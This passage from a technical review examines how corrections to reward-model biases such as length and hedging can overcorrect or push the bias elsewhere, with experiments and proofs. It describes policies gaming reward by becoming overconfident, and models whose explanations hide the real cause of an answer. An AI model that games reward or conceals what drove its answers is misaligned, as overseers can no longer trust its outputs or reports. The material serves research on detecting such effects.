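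Huang and colleagues' calibration method (2025) estimates the penalty from data. It fits a smooth curve of reward against length over many responses, then subtracts the curve. This can go wrong when the responses answer different prompts. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point each to two answers to an easy question, 100 and 200 words long, and 3 points each to two answers to a hard question, 300 and 400 words long. The model has no length bias, because the two answers to each question score the same. But a straight line through all four points rises by 0.8 per 100 words, and subtracting it creates a bias against length by putting the shorter answer to each question 0.8 points ahead.

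*Reward Bias Substitution* applied the method to five reward models, with similar results. On AlpacaEval, which contains general instructions, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models ended up favouring shorter ones, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, all five ended up favouring longer answers. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt, so these are the correlations that matter. In best-of-N tests, the length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one case.

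ODIN, a 2024 design, separates quality from length within the reward model. Two output heads share the same internal state, one scoring quality and the other length, and the policy receives only the quality score. The developer doesn't have to set a penalty per token, but the training data must make it possible to distinguish quality from length. If the better answer is nearly always the longer one, the pairs don't determine how much credit belongs to each head. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar described this ambiguity.

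### Removing a direction from the internal state

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edit the reward model's internal state just before the final layer turns it into a score. To find the direction for length, they record this state, h, for verbose correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then remove it as Anand and colleagues removed the AI-like style from language models, but with an adjustable strength α:

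$$h'=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

For length, α is 1.

If the final layer is linear with weights w, as is usual, the new score is

$$r'=r-\alpha\,(w\cdot p)(p\cdot h)$$

So this correction is also a subtraction. Roughly, p·h measures how verbose the reward model represents the answer as being, and w·p measures how much verbosity raises the reward. If verbosity lowers the reward, w·p is negative and the same operation adds back the lost points, which a fixed length penalty can't do.

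Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models correct answers to GSM8K problems in two versions, averaging 171 and 477 words, and paired each with a wrong answer, averaging 184 words. A reward model unaffected by length should choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model did no better than chance with the concise version but usually chose the verbose one. Several newer models did worse with the verbose version, sometimes choosing the short wrong answer instead. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected. Removing the length direction significantly narrowed the gap between the two versions, whichever one a model had favored, without reducing accuracy on concise answers.

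The team did the same for hedging, using plain answers and versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Before the repair, all five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged, and adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. After the repair, the effect of a hedge depended on whether the reward model could answer the question, so the repair did not simply reverse the bias. The models still scored direct answers higher when they had ranked the plain answers correctly, but they scored hedged answers higher when they had ranked the plain answers wrongly.

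The method needs little labelled data, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 didn't fall significantly. But it failed to remove sycophancy or a preference for the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that these biases depend on context and are too entangled with other features for one direction to capture. The method improved results with four of five reward models in *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares several authors with their paper, though quality fell in at least one setting.

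### Reweighting the training pairs

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) keep the original preference data but change how much each pair counts. To choose the weights, they estimate how giving a pair more weight would affect the reward model's performance on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons.

They start from a trained reward model and sample many slight variations of its parameters. For each training pair j and benchmark split i, they calculate a "susceptibility".

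$$\chi_{ij}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\ \ell_j-L\big)$$

across those settings. Here φᵢ is the loss on the benchmark split, ℓⱼ the loss on the training pair and L the average training loss. If the settings that fit pair j unusually well also tend to do well on the hard comparisons, the covariance is positive and χ is negative. Extra weight on that pair should then lower the hard loss.

The team next aims for worse performance on easy comparisons and better performance on hard ones. It targets worse performance on the easy ones because style helps a biased reward model there. The team inverts the table of susceptibilities to find the weights that should, to a first approximation, produce this change, then retrains the reward model with them. The results table shows average accuracy over five runs of a 9-billion-parameter model. The second version sets separate targets for each RM-Bench domain.

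| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the gap between easy and hard accuracy shrank from 45 points to 17, so the reward model relied much less on style. But it didn't get better at recognising correct answers. Its gain on hard comparisons almost equalled its loss on easy ones, and its accuracy fell slightly when both answers had the same style. For comparison, Wang and colleagues quote results for SteerRM, which edits a reward model with sparse autoencoders, without retraining. SteerRM gained 10.3 points on hard comparisons and lost 5.5 on easy ones, though with a different reward model.

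RM-Bench was used both to set the targets and as the main test, so RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, and accuracy on it fell in both versions. The three-target version also did much worse on RM-Bench's harmless requests, the safety prompts that a model should answer. Because every training pair has a weight, Wang and colleagues could trace most of this decline to a small class of pairs and confirm the cause by ablation. The same weights also reduced the bias in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters from the same family, and partly reduced it in a Llama model, so researchers don't have to repeat the compute-intensive sampling for every reward model.

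### Reward models that write before they judge

An ordinary reward model scores a response in a single step. A generative reward model first writes an assessment, which could help it detect errors that single-step scoring would miss.

*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) splits the assessment of two responses into two rounds. The model first picks a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems with each response. It then rereads the responses with those problems in mind and chooses a winner. The second round follows an order of priorities, which puts correctness before clarity on tasks that depend on accuracy. During reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward of 0 for a correct verdict, −10 for a wrong one and −100 for a badly formatted assessment. The team reports the best overall results on three benchmarks, including RM-Bench.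 The drawback is that every comparison requires two rounds of writing.

That reward checks the verdict but not the reasons for it. A model could still choose the longer answer and then write plausible criteria to justify the choice. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *RIGHTDIFF*. Their model lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and decorative formatting are normally immaterial. The model turns the material differences into criteria, judges both responses by each one and picks a winner. A larger language model wrote the training examples. It couldn't see the responses while drafting the criteria, so it couldn't tailor them to an answer it already favoured.

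The reward is

$$R=R_{\text{verdict}}\times\frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)} s_{ij}$$

The first factor is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second measures how well the model's stated differences and criteria match K reference points, where s is the quality of each match, from 0 to 1. If there are four reference points and the model fully matches one and half matches another, a correct verdict earns 0.375. Each statement can match only one reference point, and only the first K statements count, so neither vagueness nor a long list helps.

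The table compares this reward with a reward for the verdict alone. The last three columns come from HelpSteer3, a later dataset of human preferences with written reasons. The final column gives the rate of correct verdicts that lacked matching evidence.

| Training | RM-Bench | Accuracy | Reference evidence found | Correct but unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 73.5% | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
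| Verdict reward | 71.8% | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Full reward | 76.1% | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Training on verdicts alone slightly improved accuracy on HelpSteer3 but made the stated reasons worse, and it lowered accuracy on RM-Bench, where style often favours the worse answer. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*. Rewarding the verdict raised its accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but reduced accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. Adding a reward for agreeing with a separate model, which saw only one criterion at a time and never the verdict, raised the two figures to 76.2% and 63.4%. Also using reference criteria to guide the model during training raised them to 76.7% and 65.8%. The two papers share a lead author and much of their training data, so they aren't independent confirmations.

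RightDiff was trained with a reward for matching reference evidence, so some fall in unsupported verdicts was expected. Language models also wrote that evidence, though the team kept training examples only when the verdict agreed with the dataset's label. Chen, Huang and colleagues then used DPO to tune a 7-billion-parameter model on preferences from different reward models, and RightDiff's advantage was small. The tuned model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 42.5% with RightDiff's preferences and 41.5% with those of an ordinary Skywork reward model, up from 36.2% before tuning. The claim that RightDiff beats all open-source reward models is incorrect, because Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores higher on RM-Bench, at 82.6%. RightDiff also has to write a full assessment for each comparison.

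#### Explanations that hide their cause

A model's written reasons can also be unfaithful to what caused its answer. Suppose a user says she thinks the answer is B, and the model picks B because she said so. If its explanation leaves out her remark and gives only textbook reasons for B, it is unfaithful, even if every reason is true. This is separate from faithfulness to a source or request because it concerns what went on inside the model.

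A judge that reads only the text can't check what caused an answer, and an answer that discloses the use of a hint may look less competent. If the judge therefore preferred answers that hid such influences, a policy trained on its judgments would tend to stop disclosing them, even if they still affected its answers.

### A length penalty that raised confidence

*Reward Bias Substitution* tests how a policy changes when a correction reduces the reward available from one source. The team used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, with four runs at each length penalty λ of 0, 4 and 8.

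| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

TriviaQA is a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. The third measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so confidence unrelated to correctness would score 0.5. The penalty shortened responses by about a sixth, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence predicted correctness less well.

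Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, didn't change. A developer who checked only response length and MMLU would have concluded that the repair worked.

In the runs without a penalty, confidence, its relation to correctness, and TriviaQA accuracy all stayed at the levels of the untrained model. The changes must therefore have come from the penalty rather than from reinforcement learning alone, at least in this set-up.

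How it caused them is less certain. The team argues that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so dropping hedges shortens an answer without losing reward. That explains the rise in confidence, but not necessarily the 15-point fall in accuracy. A small model may also answer less accurately when it has less room to recall relevant facts. The experiment doesn't separate this effect of brevity from a shift of pressure towards confidence.

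A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. The team examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy, so correcting a bias towards one feature doesn't necessarily strengthen a bias towards another that correlates with it.

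### Why a fixed test set can't certify a repair

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a fix that removes a bias from one that shifts it elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the set includes the true quality of every response.

The proof keeps the test set, the reward model and the repair the same, and changes only the language model that the developer will tune. The benchmark doesn't use that model, so its score can't change. But the effect of the repair depends on which features occur together in the responses the model tends to write.

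In the simplest version, the reward adds up length, confidence and quality, with weight a on length and w on quality. The features vary according to a normal distribution with variance 1. Write ρ for the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's responses, and σ for the correlation between length and quality. If the repair removes the length term, the averages for the tuned policy change by

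$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{a\rho}{\beta}\qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{true reward}}=-\frac{a\,w\,\sigma}{\beta}$$

compared with tuning on the unrepaired reward, where β is the KL penalty. The table sets a, w and β to 1.

| ρ | σ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Real repair |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Improvement with a displaced bias |
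| −0.3 | 0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful displaced bias |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

All four starting models would get the same benchmark result. In the third row, the model's longer answers tend to be better and less confident, so removing the reward for length makes its answers worse and more confident. The GRPO experiment had this combination of results.

Benchmarks that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by four preserves the rankings but has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by four. A change of that size can make polished wrong answers far more common. Repairs often change the scale of the scores, so they can alter the policy even when the rankings stay the same.

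The theorem shows that a benchmark can fail but doesn't establish how often. Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 results show that fixed test sets can still be useful for choosing a reward model, but these sets can't guarantee that a particular repair will help a particular policy.

### What published repairs have measured

*Reward Bias Substitution* proposes tuning a policy both with and without the repair, then comparing the outputs. The developer measures the true reward and several surface features, including ones the repair didn't target. If the true reward rises and the other features don't change, the repair worked. A second theorem proves that these measurements are sufficient, but this follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes. In practice the true reward isn't available, so the developer needs a substitute, such as accuracy on factual questions.

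The team recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, using either best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run. They also recommend testing at least two starting models from different families, because the proof depends on differences between them.

The team surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported data to rule out that the bias had moved to another feature. Quality fell in at least one setting for five repairs, though two of those drops came from the team's own retests. For another twelve, the studies reported better results from a policy but didn't track the other features. For the remaining thirteen, the studies didn't measure the effect on a policy's quality. No study of the 30 repairs measured the policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment. These counts don't show that most repairs fail, since a repair can work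 even if nobody has made the right measurements.

The GRPO experiment covers only one small policy and one reward model. A larger policy might stay accurate in 170 tokens, or it might find other ways to recover the lost reward. The experiment also tests only certain features, so a policy that avoided overconfidence and sycophancy could still have turned to jargon or made-up citations. Averages can also hide changes that affect only some responses. Because TriviaQA tests facts rather than faithfulness to a source, the experiment can't show whether a length penalty would make summaries leave out information their readers need.
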